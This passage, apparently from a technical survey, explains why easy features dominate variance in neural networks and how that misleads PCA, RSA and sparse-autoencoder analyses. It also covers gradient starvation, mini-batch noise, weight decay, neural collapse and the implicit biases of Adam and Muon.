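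R² = 1 − Σ‖φ(x) − φ̂(x)‖² / Σ‖φ(x)‖²,

where both sums run over inputs that played no part in fitting the regression. Because variance depends on squared distance, a feature that explains ten times as much variance as another moves the activity only about 3.2 times as far, if both features take two equally common values.

### One bit against the parity of four

The main experiment used one input bit as the easy feature and the parity of four others (whether their sum was odd) as the hard one. The network had four hidden layers, and the easy bit was repeated in four input positions so that both features involved the same number of inputs. Using a single position made the gap between the features slightly smaller but did not change the overall result.

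In *Representation biases*, a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), the networks learned both features perfectly, but the easy one explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one, parity, only around 5%. Most individual neurons also responded to the easy feature. Even those that carried information about parity tended to carry more about the easy feature.

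Lampinen and colleagues tested whether the network used both encodings. For each feature, they took the difference between the layer's average activity for the feature's two values, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference from the layer's activity. This could reverse the network's answers about that feature on every input without changing its answers about the other. Reversing the answers about parity took a smaller change than reversing those about the easy bit, so parity's weak encoding was enough to control the parity output.

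Before training, a linear probe could already read the easy feature from the network with at least 98% accuracy. The network learned to output this feature almost immediately, but the variance the feature explained kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was learning parity. Cross-entropy loss could cause some continued growth, but it doesn't explain why the growth sped up then.

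Lampinen and colleagues suggest that some cooperative pressure exists between the features, but they don't identify its source. They measured single neurons and found that those that ended up with the strongest parity signals had started with the strongest signals about the easy bit. These easy-bit signals grew as the network learned parity, and many neurons' responses to other inputs grew too. Learning parity may therefore enlarge the weights of the neurons involved and amplify their other signals. In that case, the easy feature's growth would be a side effect and need not help the network, but no experiment has tested this.

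In networks with four outputs, adding hard features to the task increased the variance explained by easier ones, and adding easy features reduced the variance explained by harder ones.

### Why learning order is only part of the explanation

If the easy feature takes up more space because the network learns it first, teaching the network parity first should remove the gap. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on parity until they learned it, then added the easy feature. The gap narrowed, but the easy feature soon took up more space than parity. Training the easy feature first made little difference, since networks learn it first anyway.

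A hard feature also takes up less space because a network can compute it in several ways, each of which produces much activity that the feature itself doesn't explain. For example, the table shows the activity of two neurons in two possible networks that compute XOR, the parity of two bits.

| Input bits | Neurons computing OR and AND | Neurons computing "only the first" and "only the second" |
|---|---|---|
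| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Subtracting AND from OR gives XOR, and so does adding the two "only" neurons. Both layers compute only XOR, but its value explains just a third of the variance in each layer. The rest comes from differences between inputs with the same XOR. For example, the OR and AND neurons respond differently to (0, 0) and (1, 1), although XOR is 0 for both. By contrast, a single bit explains all the variance in a neuron that copies it.

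The two layers also discard different information, so no function can convert one into the other. Gradient descent finds different solutions of this kind. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues trained two-neuron ReLU networks on XOR from random starting weights and obtained six distinct solutions in two families (*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, 2026). Two inputs that produced similar activity in one family generally did not in the other.

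Lampinen and colleagues measured how much variance all 16 patterns of the four parity bits explained together, which includes variance that parity itself misses. When the network learned the easy feature and parity at the same time, the easy feature still explained considerably more. When it learned parity first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the parity patterns explained slightly more. Closing the gap therefore required both using the broader measure and training the network on parity first.

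However, this broader measure favors the hard feature because it counts any trace of the four bits, whether or not the network uses it to compute parity. In untrained networks, the 16 patterns already explained more variance than the easy feature. Some of the variance that closes the gap could therefore come from the starting weights.

### When other features dominate

Lampinen and colleagues compared features present in half the inputs with equally difficult features present in 10%. Networks learned both kinds perfectly, but the common features explained more variance. They suggest that common features are learned earlier because they receive more updates. But part of the difference arises because a rare feature varies less across inputs. A yes-or-no feature present in 10% of inputs has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, compared with 0.25 for one present in half. If both shifted the network's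 activity by the same distance, the rare feature would explain only 36% as much variance.

In Transformers that read a string of letters and then output eight of its features one after another, earlier features generally explained more variance in the layer just before the output. Output order had little effect in the encoder, the part of the network that reads the input.

The number of possible answers also affected how much variance a feature explained. In Transformers trained on artificial English sentences, a noun's identity explained more variance near the output than whether it was singular or plural. Each possible answer has its own output unit, so a feature with many answers has to separate the activity into more groups.

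The simplest feature didn't always explain the most variance. In Transformers that processed nested brackets, the type of the first bracket explained the most just before the output, but the maximum nesting depth explained the most in the encoder.

Some image classifiers are a clearer exception. Lampinen and colleagues trained convolutional networks to report an object's colour, texture and shape. Colour was the easiest to learn and explained the most variance in ordinary networks. ResNets, which have residual connections that carry a layer's input past it, also learned colour first and shape last. Colour briefly explained the most variance in these networks during training, but shape then overtook it.

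One proposed explanation is that residual connections favour features that combine information from large areas. But adding them to the networks that took bit strings as input did not reverse those networks' bias towards the easy feature. The ResNet result also depended on the task. Colour and texture explained more variance than shape when the images contained two irrelevant objects and each property had only two possible labels.

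Among the networks that read bit strings, deeper ones had larger gaps between easy and hard features, while width made little difference. Smaller starting weights also widened the gap somewhat. All the optimisers tested gave similar results without dropout. With moderate dropout, networks trained with Adam encoded the hard feature slightly more strongly than the easy one, but the easy feature remained stronger in those trained with SGD.

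The reversal with Adam appeared only at the very end of training. The easy feature still dominated when networks got 90% to 95% of the parity answers right. Transformers also kept roughly the usual order under dropout. Lampinen and colleagues expect large models to resemble the earlier stage, because people rarely train them to full convergence.

### How two computations can look like one

Researchers often plot a layer's activity along its first two principal components, the directions in which it varies most. When Lampinen and colleagues did this for a network that had learned both features, they saw two clusters, one for each value of the easy bit. Parity had almost no visible effect on the plot, so the network appeared to have learned only the easy feature.

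Parity appeared along the third component instead. Each additional easy feature moved it one component lower, so with four easy features it appeared only along the sixth. In one network, keeping only the top two components left the easy answers perfect, but accuracy on parity stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) can be misleading for the same reason. It measures how similar a network's activity is for each pair of inputs, then correlates the resulting table with another network's. The layer with units of ±3 and ±1 computes both features equally well. But if similarity is the dot product of two activity patterns, the layer's table over many inputs has a correlation of 0.99 with that of a network encoding only the first feature, and 0.11 with that of a network encoding only the second.

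Similarly, the trained networks that computed two parities resembled one another less than they resembled those that computed only easy features. Measuring similarity by the angle between activity patterns, which ignores their overall size, gave much the same result.

This is a problem for comparisons between models and brains. Researchers often treat the accuracy with which one person's brain activity predicts another's as the most they can expect from a model. *Representation biases* points out that a model could reach this accuracy without performing the harder computations. In its simulations, networks trained on several easy tasks matched networks trained on hard tasks better than the hard-task networks matched one another, even though the easy-task networks could not do the hard tasks.

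Sparse autoencoders may have a similar bias, because they learn to reconstruct a layer's activity with the smallest squared error, and capturing high-variance features reduces that error most. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives some evidence for this in autoencoders that keep only the most active features for each input. When a few directions carry most of the variance, these autoencoders select the same small group of features for nearly every input. In one test on the model Evo 1, 71% of the autoencoder's features remained inactive even after the researchers subtracted the average activity. The active features had a median variance 2.9 times that of the inactive ones, though some low-variance features were also active.

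Hard features could be at a further disadvantage if their variance spreads over many directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves a related result for an idealised form of sparse decoding. At a fixed level of sparsity, the recovered part of a signal shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions it spreads over. A simple cue that accompanies reasoning, such as the word "wait", can be recovered while the more varied signal is lost. The theorem does not cover the full process of training an autoencoder.

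High variance in a language model can come from something other than an easy feature. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured the variance along the first principal component of Pythia-160M. After one of the middle layers, this direction accounted for 93% of the variance, compared with about 4% in untrained copies. It accounted for 64% after the last layer, but only 6% after the final normalisation, just before the readout. Most of the variance in the middle of the model is therefore a poor guide to what the readout receives.

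Ignoring variance and giving every dimension equal weight would mostly emphasise irrelevant activity, because the network with two outputs can use at most two dimensions of its last hidden layer. Interventions can show that a feature affects the output, but researchers usually use the same variance-based tools to choose which features to test. A strong intervention on one feature can also hide the contribution of another.

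The extra variance can affect what a network learns next. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activity of networks that had already learned an easy feature and a hard one. The two features predicted the new label equally well. When both were weak predictors, the classifiers relied on them about equally. As both became more reliable, the classifiers increasingly favoured the easy one.

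### Whether a network's function determines feature strength

Rescaling neurons is one way to change a feature's strength without changing the output. Theiss and colleagues examined known ways to change the weights of nonlinear networks with one hidden layer while preserving the function they compute. They proved that all of them act on the hidden activity by adding, duplicating or rescaling features, or by undoing one of these changes.

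For a ReLU network, the table of similarities that RSA uses is a weighted sum,

Σ γₖfₖfₖᵀ,

where fₖ is one neuron's pattern of activity across the inputs. Rescaling can give the weights γₖ any positive values without affecting the output. Wider networks can also include more auxiliary patterns, which add to the similarities but make no net contribution to the output. If the test inputs are few enough relative to their dimension, a sufficiently wide network can match almost any reference table nearly perfectly, or nearly reverse it, while computing the same function.

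Minimising the sum of squared weights removes much of this freedom. Under certain conditions, the auxiliary patterns disappear and each remaining pattern's weight depends on how much it contributes to the output. This theorem concerns patterns computed by single neurons, whereas XOR and parity usually need several. It is therefore compatible with the finding in *Representation biases* that the preference for easy features generally persists under weight decay. In the XOR table, minimising the weights rescales the two "only" neurons equally, so XOR still explains only a third of the variance.

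Random noise in the weights could also favour particular representations. Braun and colleagues proved that in two-layer linear networks, suitably scaled noise adds a penalty proportional to the total squared activity plus the total squared readout weights. The solutions most robust to this noise therefore remove irrelevant information. In ReLU networks that classified handwritten digits, adding unused neurons or rescaling existing ones made accuracy fall faster under such noise. Duplicating neurons did less damage because the noise in the copies partly averaged out.

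*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) argues that hard tasks leave little room for different solutions if networks have no neurons to spare. It proves that if a linear map plus a constant shift converts one network's activity into another's at two successive layers, then the neurons whose nonlinearity the task uses must match one to one in the earlier layer. The theorem guarantees a match only for the neurons the task requires, so if a task requires 50 neurons in a layer of 500, the guarantee covers 10% of the layer. Matching ReLU neurons can also differ by any nonzero scale factor, so even a complete match does not determine how strongly a network represents each feature.

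## What stops or removes redundant features

Training can prevent redundant features from forming or remove them later. A network learns strong features first, which reduces the error that would otherwise lead it to learn weaker ones. Mini-batch noise and weight decay also shrink weights unless the loss gradient counteracts them, so a network can lose features it has already learned.

### Strong features come first

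*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) calculates the order in which a linear network with one hidden layer learns. It splits the task into modes, each linking a pattern across the inputs to a pattern across the outputs. A mode's strength, s, measures how closely the two patterns go together in the training data. If a is the mode's weight into the hidden layer and b is its weight out, the network has fully learned the mode when ab = s.

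When a and b start equal and small, their product u = ab follows

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. As with the squared weights in the earlier two-feature model, u grows by a nearly constant percentage per step while it is tiny. This percentage is proportional to s. The time needed to learn a mode is roughly proportional to 1/s.

Suppose modes of strength 2 and 1 both start at u = 0.0001, with τ = 1. The network has learned half of the stronger mode by time 2.5, when the weaker one has reached only 1.4% of its final size. It doesn't learn half of the weaker mode until time 4.6. When the strengths differ more, the loss falls in sudden drops separated by long plateaus.

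This order only delays the weaker modes. In Saxe and colleagues' setting, each mode reduces a different part of the error, so the network eventually learns all of them if its hidden layer is wide enough. A layer with fewer units than modes keeps only the strongest modes, because every other solution is unstable. The order also doesn't prevent copies, because two identical inputs belong to the same mode and a linear network learns them together.

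The formula assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and that the starting weights already line up with the modes. It was also a good approximation for linear networks with small random starting weights, and for a tanh network on one dataset with a tree-like structure. Saxe and colleagues warn, however, that nonlinear networks may behave differently on other tasks. Later proofs of this stepwise learning cover linear networks, and two-layer nonlinear networks on particular training data. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), proving that learning is stepwise throughout training remains an open problem, especially in deeper networks.

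### How one feature starves another

Delay can turn into exclusion when two features predict the same label, because learning one reduces the error that drives the other. With the logistic loss, an example with margin m contributes to the gradient in proportion to

1/(1 + eᵐ).

The gradient is close to its largest possible size for a badly wrong answer and half that size when the classifier is undecided. If colour alone gives a margin of 5, shape receives only 0.67% of the largest possible gradient. This is why shape caught up so slowly in the earlier example, where colour started with a weight of 5.

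*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) defines the effect by where training ends rather than how fast it gets there. One feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the network's final response to the second. Suppose there is one training example, with colour and shape signals of size 1, and the loss includes a penalty of 0.005 times the sum of squared weights. At the lowest loss, each feature contributes 1.96 to the score. Tripling the colour signal lowers shape's contribution to 0.52, although the shape signal hasn't changed.

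Pezeshki and colleagues proved that starvation occurs in lazily trained networks with weight decay when two features of unequal strength are slightly coupled. They also demonstrated it in a two-layer ReLU network with 500 hidden units, trained to separate two curved groups of points. When a straight line could barely separate the groups, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Training for longer, adding weight decay or dropout, and switching to Adam did not change this. When the groups were shifted slightly so that no straight line could separate them, the network used both coordinates.

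Spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs instead of large weights, did help. The penalty stops the network from becoming very confident on the basis of one feature, so some error remains to train the others. Pezeshki and colleagues tested it on coloured handwritten digits, which a network had to sort into 0–4 and 5–9. Colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in testing. A quarter of the labels were wrong, which limited a classifier based on the digits' shapes to 75% accuracy.

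The network trained in the ordinary way scored 23.7% on the test images, and the one trained with spectral decoupling scored 68.4%. The second network still used colour. On coloured images with the digits removed, both networks scored 9.4%, as expected if they relied on colour when they had nothing else. But the second network was less confident about colour and had also learned shape, which outweighed colour when both were present. The researchers used test data to choose the training settings, so the experiment shows that starvation is avoidable but not how well the method would work on an unknown test set.

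Starvation may prevent overfitting to weaker features, which is useful if the dominant feature is just as reliable on new data. Starvation depends on the dominant feature classifying examples correctly. If colour gives a green tomato a margin of −5, that example contributes 0.993 to the gradient, so the network can still learn shape from it. Starvation limits how much the output depends on a feature, but doesn't erase what the random starting weights already encode.

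### Noise can favour simpler solutions

Noise in the inputs can make a simple function as accurate as the true one. Suppose the label is 1 only when three random bits are all 1, and each bit then has a 25% chance of flipping before the network receives it. When the network receives three ones, the probability that all three were originally ones is 0.75³, or 42%. The network is therefore most accurate if it ignores the bits and always answers 0.

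In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on noisy bit strings like these and tested them on clean ones. The transformers learned parities of a few bits and majorities of an odd number of bits, for which the true function is also the best one on noisy data. They typically failed to learn random functions of a few bits, even when their accuracy on noisy data was close to the best possible. Peters and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias combined with noise, which usually makes the best function simpler. The failure therefore comes partly from the data, since learning the true function may not improve accuracy on noisy strings.

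Networks can also mostly ignore noise unrelated to the label. In *Gradient Descent Robustly Learns the Intrinsic Dimension of Data* (2025), Zhang, Gao and colleagues simplified images until they varied along only 20 directions, then surrounded them with random background patches. As the noise increased, the number of substantial directions in the data rose sharply, but the number in the filters of a two-layer convolutional network stayed close to 20.

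They proved a similar result for small starting weights and a fixed readout, using a measure called stable rank. This is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values (its strengths along separate directions) divided by the largest squared singular value. Weak directions add little to it, so a filter matrix with 20 directions of strength 1 and 100 of strength 0.1 has a stable rank of 21. The network could therefore still encode weak traces of the background.

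### Mini-batch noise removes unused inputs

Random differences between batches can remove information that full-batch gradient descent would leave behind. In the earlier diagonal network that had to output x₁, the irrelevant input x₂ stayed in the hidden layer because gradient descent stops reducing u² − v² once the error is zero. (Here u and v are the incoming and outgoing weights of x₂'s hidden unit.)

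Each step of size η shrinks the difference u² − v² by a fraction η²r², where r is the average over the batch of the output error times x₂. If the labels are noisy and the batches small, r keeps fluctuating around zero. If a single example's contribution to r has variance R², then r² averages R²/b for batches of b examples, and the difference shrinks by an average fraction of η²R²/b per step. Since the loss keeps uv close to zero, u and v both shrink towards zero, and the hidden layer gradually stops representing x₂.

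With η = 0.1, R² = 1 and b = 10, the difference halves about every 690 steps. With batches of 100, it halves about every 6,900 steps. Larger steps also cover more training time, so the effect over a fixed training time is proportional to η/b, the step size divided by the batch size.

Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024) proved in *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect* that batch noise also speeds up removal while the network is still fitting the data. In a linear network of any depth, each step shrinks the first-layer weights on irrelevant inputs by an amount that varies from batch to batch. If one batch shrinks a weight by 5% and the next by 15%, the weight ends at 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.8075 of its original size, whereas two steps of 10% would leave it at 0.81. The difference is tiny after two steps but accumulates over many.

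Without this noise, the first layer rarely drops every irrelevant input. In a diagonal network with random starting weights, once one layer's weight for an irrelevant input reaches zero, the other layers' weights for that input stop shrinking. Beneventano and colleagues showed that with two layers and ten irrelevant inputs, full-batch gradient descent has less than a one in 1,000 chance of removing all ten in the first layer. In their experiments on artificial functions and handwritten digits, networks trained with different batch sizes reached similar losses, but those trained with smaller batches had less weight left on irrelevant inputs.

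The theory assumes that irrelevant inputs are uncorrelated with relevant ones, which excludes redundant features such as shape when colour already predicts the label. It therefore explains how training removes auxiliary information, but not how it selects between two good predictors. ReLU networks are also less predictable, because an input that is uncorrelated with the error overall may be correlated with it on the examples that activate a particular neuron, and its weight can then grow. In deeper diagonal networks, removal may take extremely long, since the theorem's bound on the time grows doubly exponentially with depth.

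The optimiser Muon learns features in parallel when it uses the whole dataset at each step. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) showed in *From Parallel to Sequential* that the noise from small batches makes it learn them one at a time instead.

### A single training run loses features

Zhang and Bottou's experiments suggest that whole groups of features can disappear in large image classifiers. The table adds a much wider network to the earlier comparison of ImageNet features on iNaturalist.

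| Network | Weights | Accuracy on iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 37.9% |
| One ResNet-50 with layers four times as wide | 375 million | 38.7% |
| Four ResNet-50s joined and trained as one | 94 million | 41.9% |
| Four ResNet-50s trained separately, then joined | 94 million | 46.6% |

Making a single network much wider barely helped. To find out why joint training did worse, Zhang and Bottou tested each of the four jointly trained subnetworks on its own, fitting a new linear classifier to its features. One got 74.3% of the ImageNet training images right, while the others got 9.3%, 1.0% and 0.4%, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

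Gradient starvation offers one explanation. The subnetworks shared a single error, so whichever learned fastest would have left little for the others to correct. But starvation alone doesn't explain why two of them did so badly, because even random networks usually preserve some readable information about images. Training may have erased information from these two as well as failing to add any, possibly because it used weight decay.

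Training several networks together can also remove most of the benefit of having more than one. When Zhang and Bottou joined four separately trained networks and then trained all their weights together on iNaturalist, accuracy was 64.5%, compared with 64.2% for one network. Training each network on iNaturalist separately before joining them gave 68.4%.

Zhang and Bottou also looked for features that come and go within a single training run. They trained a network with a large step size, saved five copies at different stages, and joined the copies' features. The combined network learned new image categories from a few examples about as well as five separately trained networks, and substantially better than the best single copy. They conclude that a network learns diverse features during training and then loses them. The comparison doesn't rule out that some of the gain came from averaging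 out noise in features that all five copies share.

In another experiment, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, with and without weight decay, then froze it and trained a linear classifier on the other dataset.

| Network trained on | Tested on | Without weight decay | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 49.7% | 29.2% |
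| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | 70.4% | 76.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.9% | 75.9% |

Weight decay improved accuracy on the original task in both cases but made the features less useful for the other task. This drop in usefulness was much larger for the network trained on ten classes. This makes sense if a task with 100 classes requires more features, leaving fewer for weight decay to remove.

The strength of the weight decay is uncertain, because the paper gives it as 5 × 10⁻⁴ in one place and 4 × 10⁻⁵ in another. Under the reported training schedule, and ignoring the effects of normalisation layers, the smaller value would shrink an unused weight to about a fifth of its starting size, while the larger value would shrink it by a factor of roughly 300 million.

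### Neural collapse

Long training can remove most of the variation within each class from a classifier's last hidden layer. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of image classifier on seven datasets, and continued long after the networks had classified nearly all the training images correctly. They observed four changes, which together they named neural collapse:

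- The activity for every image in a class converges to the class average.
- The class averages become equally long and equally far apart, measured from the overall average. With three classes, they form an equilateral triangle.
- The readout weights for each class line up with that class's average.
- The network chooses the class whose average is closest to the image's activity.

Collapse happens partly because variation within a class makes the activity larger without raising the correct answer's score, while weight decay limits the size of the weights that produce the activity. In a fully collapsed layer, all training photographs of ripe bananas would produce identical activity, so no information about the bananas' size or position would remain.

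Complete collapse would still allow redundant copies of features. With ten classes, the class averages span only nine dimensions, so a layer of 512 neurons has to repeat the same nine signals many times.

In practice, collapse is incomplete. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged CIFAR-10's ten classes into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a ResNet-18 on the merged labels until its activity formed five tight clusters. Each cluster still contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes.

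The researchers then recovered the original classes without using their labels. They used a clustering algorithm to split each of the five groups in two, then trained a linear classifier on the resulting ten groups. After they matched the groups to the class names, the classifier reached 93% accuracy on new images, close to the accuracy of a network trained on all ten labels. The smaller clusters were still visible after 1,000 epochs.

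Some of the surviving information may be a by-product of useful computation. Airplanes and dogs look very different, so a network might recognise them separately and then give both the same label. Results on CIFAR-100 fit this explanation. When Yang and colleagues trained a network on the dataset's 20 official groups of related classes, bicycles and motorcycles overlapped within the vehicle group, but both remained separate from buses and trains. Randomly merged classes, which had less in common, separated more clearly.

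Architecture matters too. Among image classifiers, Yang and colleagues found this fine structure in ResNets and DenseNets but not in VGG. They also proved that gradient descent can keep two groups apart even when they share a label, but only for networks with one hidden layer and a fixed readout, trained on artificial data.

Collapse on the training images also doesn't guarantee good features for new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) reports several settings in which more collapse on training data came with lower accuracy on new images or other tasks.

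Earlier layers retain more of the variation within classes than later layers do. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* that each layer of a trained linear network reduces this variation, relative to the differences between classes, by a roughly constant factor. If that factor is ten, the activity two layers before the end has 100 times as much relative variation as the final activity. This helps explain why engineers often get better results on a new task by discarding a network's last few layers.

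The proof assumes that the inputs are nearly orthogonal and that the weights already have a small norm and low rank, so it describes what such a network does rather than how training produces one. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in the deeper layers of nonlinear networks.

### Does weight decay create or remove redundancy?

Zhang and Bottou's results suggest that weight decay removes features, yet Doimo and colleagues found copies of features only in networks trained with weight decay. Both results make sense if weight decay adds copies of features the network uses and removes distinct features it doesn't use. This is an inference, since neither study measured both copying and transfer to a new task in the same networks.

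Weight decay can remove information from a layer and make its neurons more redundant at the same time. Suppose two neurons carry the same useful feature, but each also carries different information left over from its random starting weights. If the useful and leftover parts both have a variance of 1, the neurons' activities have a correlation of 0.5. The loss maintains the useful part, while weight decay shrinks the rest. When the leftover part has shrunk to a tenth of its original size, its variance is 0.01 and the correlation is 0.99. The neurons have become near-copies without learning anything new, and the layer contains less distinct information.

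Copies can also add less to the sum of squared weights than distinct features do. Neurons in the last hidden layer can share all the earlier layers, so an extra copy needs only its own incoming and outgoing weights. As in the two-layer networks discussed earlier, splitting a signal among such copies doesn't change the sum of squared weights. A distinct feature may need its own weights in every layer. If each feature has a separate chain of five weights, producing an output with two equal chains instead of one increases the sum of squares by 52%. This could also help explain why Zhang and Bottou's network relied almost entirely on one of its four subnetworks, which shared no layers before the readout. Normalisation layers complicate the calculation in real ResNets.

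Doimo and colleagues found no copies in their ImageNet classifier, which is compatible with this account. That network also used weight decay, but it still misclassified some training images, so it may have needed its neurons for distinct features.

Yang and colleagues trained a network with weight decay on merged CIFAR-10 classes, and it still preserved distinctions that its labels didn't require. This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that weight decay removes unused features. The idea holds here only if the network used those distinctions to work out the merged label. Weight decay therefore doesn't always remove features that the label doesn't require.

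Weight decay may have weakened some features without removing them, which could also explain Zhang and Bottou's transfer results. A linear classifier trained by gradient descent learns from a feature at a rate proportional to the feature's variance, so a feature a tenth as large takes about 100 times as long to learn. The classifiers in the CIFAR experiment could therefore have missed features that were still present. Rescaling the frozen activity to have equal variance in every direction before training the classifier would help test this. If accuracy on the new task recovered, weight decay had mainly shrunk the features. If accuracy stayed low, the features were probably gone or too weak to distinguish from noise.

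## How the choice of optimiser changes the result

Most of the results so far concern gradient descent, which researchers rarely use to train large language models. They mostly use Adam, and some, including the developers of DeepSeek-V4, have switched to Muon. Both optimisers start from the gradient but change the relative sizes of its parts, so they can divide weight between features differently even when the data, the network and the loss stay the same.

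### Adam gives weak features larger steps

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight: m, the average of its recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. It then changes the weight by

−η · m/(√v + ε),

where η is the step size and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a weight's gradient g stays roughly constant, m is close to g and √v is close to |g|. The step is then close to η in size and depends only on the gradient's sign. A weight with a gradient of 0.001 moves as far as one with a gradient of 1.

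*The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) tested how much of Adam's behaviour the sign of its updates explains. One variant kept the sign of m, Adam's running average of gradients, but gave every weight the same step size, and it performed very similarly to the original. Theorists therefore often study sign updates instead of Adam.

In the linear model with inputs (1, 2) and a target of 1, both weights have gradients of the same sign, so sign updates with η = 0.1 move them together from (0, 0) to (0.3, 0.3) in three steps. The prediction is then 0.9. Another full step would overshoot, so the step size has to shrink for the weights to settle at (1/3, 1/3). There, the weaker copy supplies 33% of the prediction, compared with 20% under gradient descent. In general, a copy's share is proportional to its strength under sign updates, instead of the square of its strength as under gradient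 descent. A copy with a tenth of the other's strength supplies 9% of the prediction rather than 1%.

*The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017) proved that Adam itself reaches this solution from zero. The proof covers any linear regression that weights of equal size fit exactly, if each weight has the same sign as its first update. Of all the weights that fit the example, (1/3, 1/3) has the smallest maximum, while (0.2, 0.4) has the smallest sum of squares.

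Sign updates make a much bigger difference in the diagonal networks, where gradient descent from small weights concentrated almost everything on one copy.

| Model | Copy measured | Its share under gradient descent | Its share under sign updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| w, inputs 1 and 2 | Weaker input | 20% | 33% |
| w = u², inputs 1 and 2, both u start at 0.01 | Weaker input | 0.7% | 33% |
| w = u³, identical inputs, u starts at 0.010 and 0.009 | Smaller start | 0.06% | 49.9% |

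Sign updates add the same amount to both values of u, so an early lead stays the same size instead of compounding. In the last row, a gap of 0.001 hardly matters once both values have grown to about 0.79. These figures assume tiny steps and exact signs, so a real run of Adam would only approximate them.

### Muon equalises directions

Muon treats each layer's weights as a matrix. A singular value decomposition splits the gradient matrix into separate directions, each linking a pattern in the layer's inputs to a pattern in its outputs:

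G = UΣVᵀ.

The diagonal matrix Σ holds the directions' strengths (the singular values). Muon replaces G with UVᵀ, which sets every nonzero strength to 1. If G has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, gradient descent moves the first weight twice as far as the second, while Muon moves both equally far. In practice, Muon averages recent gradients and then applies a polynomial to the matrix five times, which makes the strengths roughly equal with much less computation than an exact decomposition.

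Unlike Adam, Muon does not favour weaker copies. If x₂ is always twice x₁, each row of the gradient matrix for the weights applied to them is a multiple of (1, 2), so the matrix contains only one direction. Muon changes only the length of the step along that direction. If the weights start at zero, the weaker copy still supplies 20% of the prediction. Muon's equalising affects features that vary separately, such as colour and shape in a varied set of fruit.

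### Which margin each optimiser maximises

Gradient descent on cross-entropy moves a linear classifier towards the largest Euclidean margin. Adam and Muon favour margins defined by other measures of the size of the weights. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) identifies these measures for a class of deep networks.

| Optimiser | How its margin measures the size of the weights |
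|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | Square root of the sum of squares |
| Adam, or sign updates with momentum | Largest absolute weight |
| Muon | Largest singular value of any weight matrix |

Adam's measure of weight size favours surplus features the most. It depends only on the largest weight, so any feature that helps on every example can be given a weight equal to the largest without increasing the measure. If colour supplies a signal of 2 and shape a signal of 1, shape contributes a third of the maximum margin under this measure and a fifth under the Euclidean one.

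The theorems cover two-class problems and networks without bias terms whose outputs change smoothly with the weights. Squared ReLUs qualify, but ordinary ReLUs need a further assumption. Training must use the whole dataset in infinitely small steps, with a learning rate that decays at a suitable speed. Gronich and Vardi also assume that the weights settle into a direction that classifies every example correctly. They leave out Adam's ε and assume that Muon equalises the strengths exactly. These results guarantee only a stationary point, as does Lyu and Li's theorem for gradient descent.

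In the experiments, two-layer networks were trained to classify 2,048 handwritten digits as odd or even until the loss reached 10⁻⁸. Normalised gradient descent achieved the largest margin by the first measure, Adam and sign updates by the second, and Muon by the third. The pattern also held for ordinary ReLUs.

Practical versions of these optimisers may lose their distinctive biases very late in training. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that Muon, as used in practice, ends up maximising the Euclidean margin in linear classification. Muon divides the gradient by its overall size plus a small constant before applying the polynomial. Once the gradient is far smaller than that constant, Muon is effectively dividing by the constant alone. The polynomial multiplies very small values by a nearly fixed factor, so the step becomes proportional to the gradient,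 as in gradient descent.

They confirmed this with a classifier whose two signals had strengths of 2 and 1. Over 500,000 steps, the ratio between its weights approached 2, as it would under gradient descent, and did so sooner when the constant was larger. Removing the constant did not produce the margin in the table either. The five polynomial steps equalise strengths only roughly, and here they overcorrected, so the weaker signal would supply 40% to 47% of the score instead of 33%.

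Gronich and Vardi note that earlier work found that Adam similarly returns to the Euclidean margin when ε dominates the denominator. They leave ε out because it is usually negligible during real training. On that view, the optimisers' distinctive biases describe a network at the end of training better than the theoretical endpoint does. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026) reports that small batches can also produce a fundamentally different bias from full-batch training.

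### Why sign updates use a second input

Sign updates can change which features neurons learn during training, as well as the margin at the end. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied a task with two useful inputs, one much easier to use than the other. In one version, negative examples cluster around (−0.375, 0), and positive examples cluster around (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3). The first coordinate alone classifies most examples correctly. The best boundary bends to use the second coordinate too, because examples far above or below the horizontal axis are usually positive.

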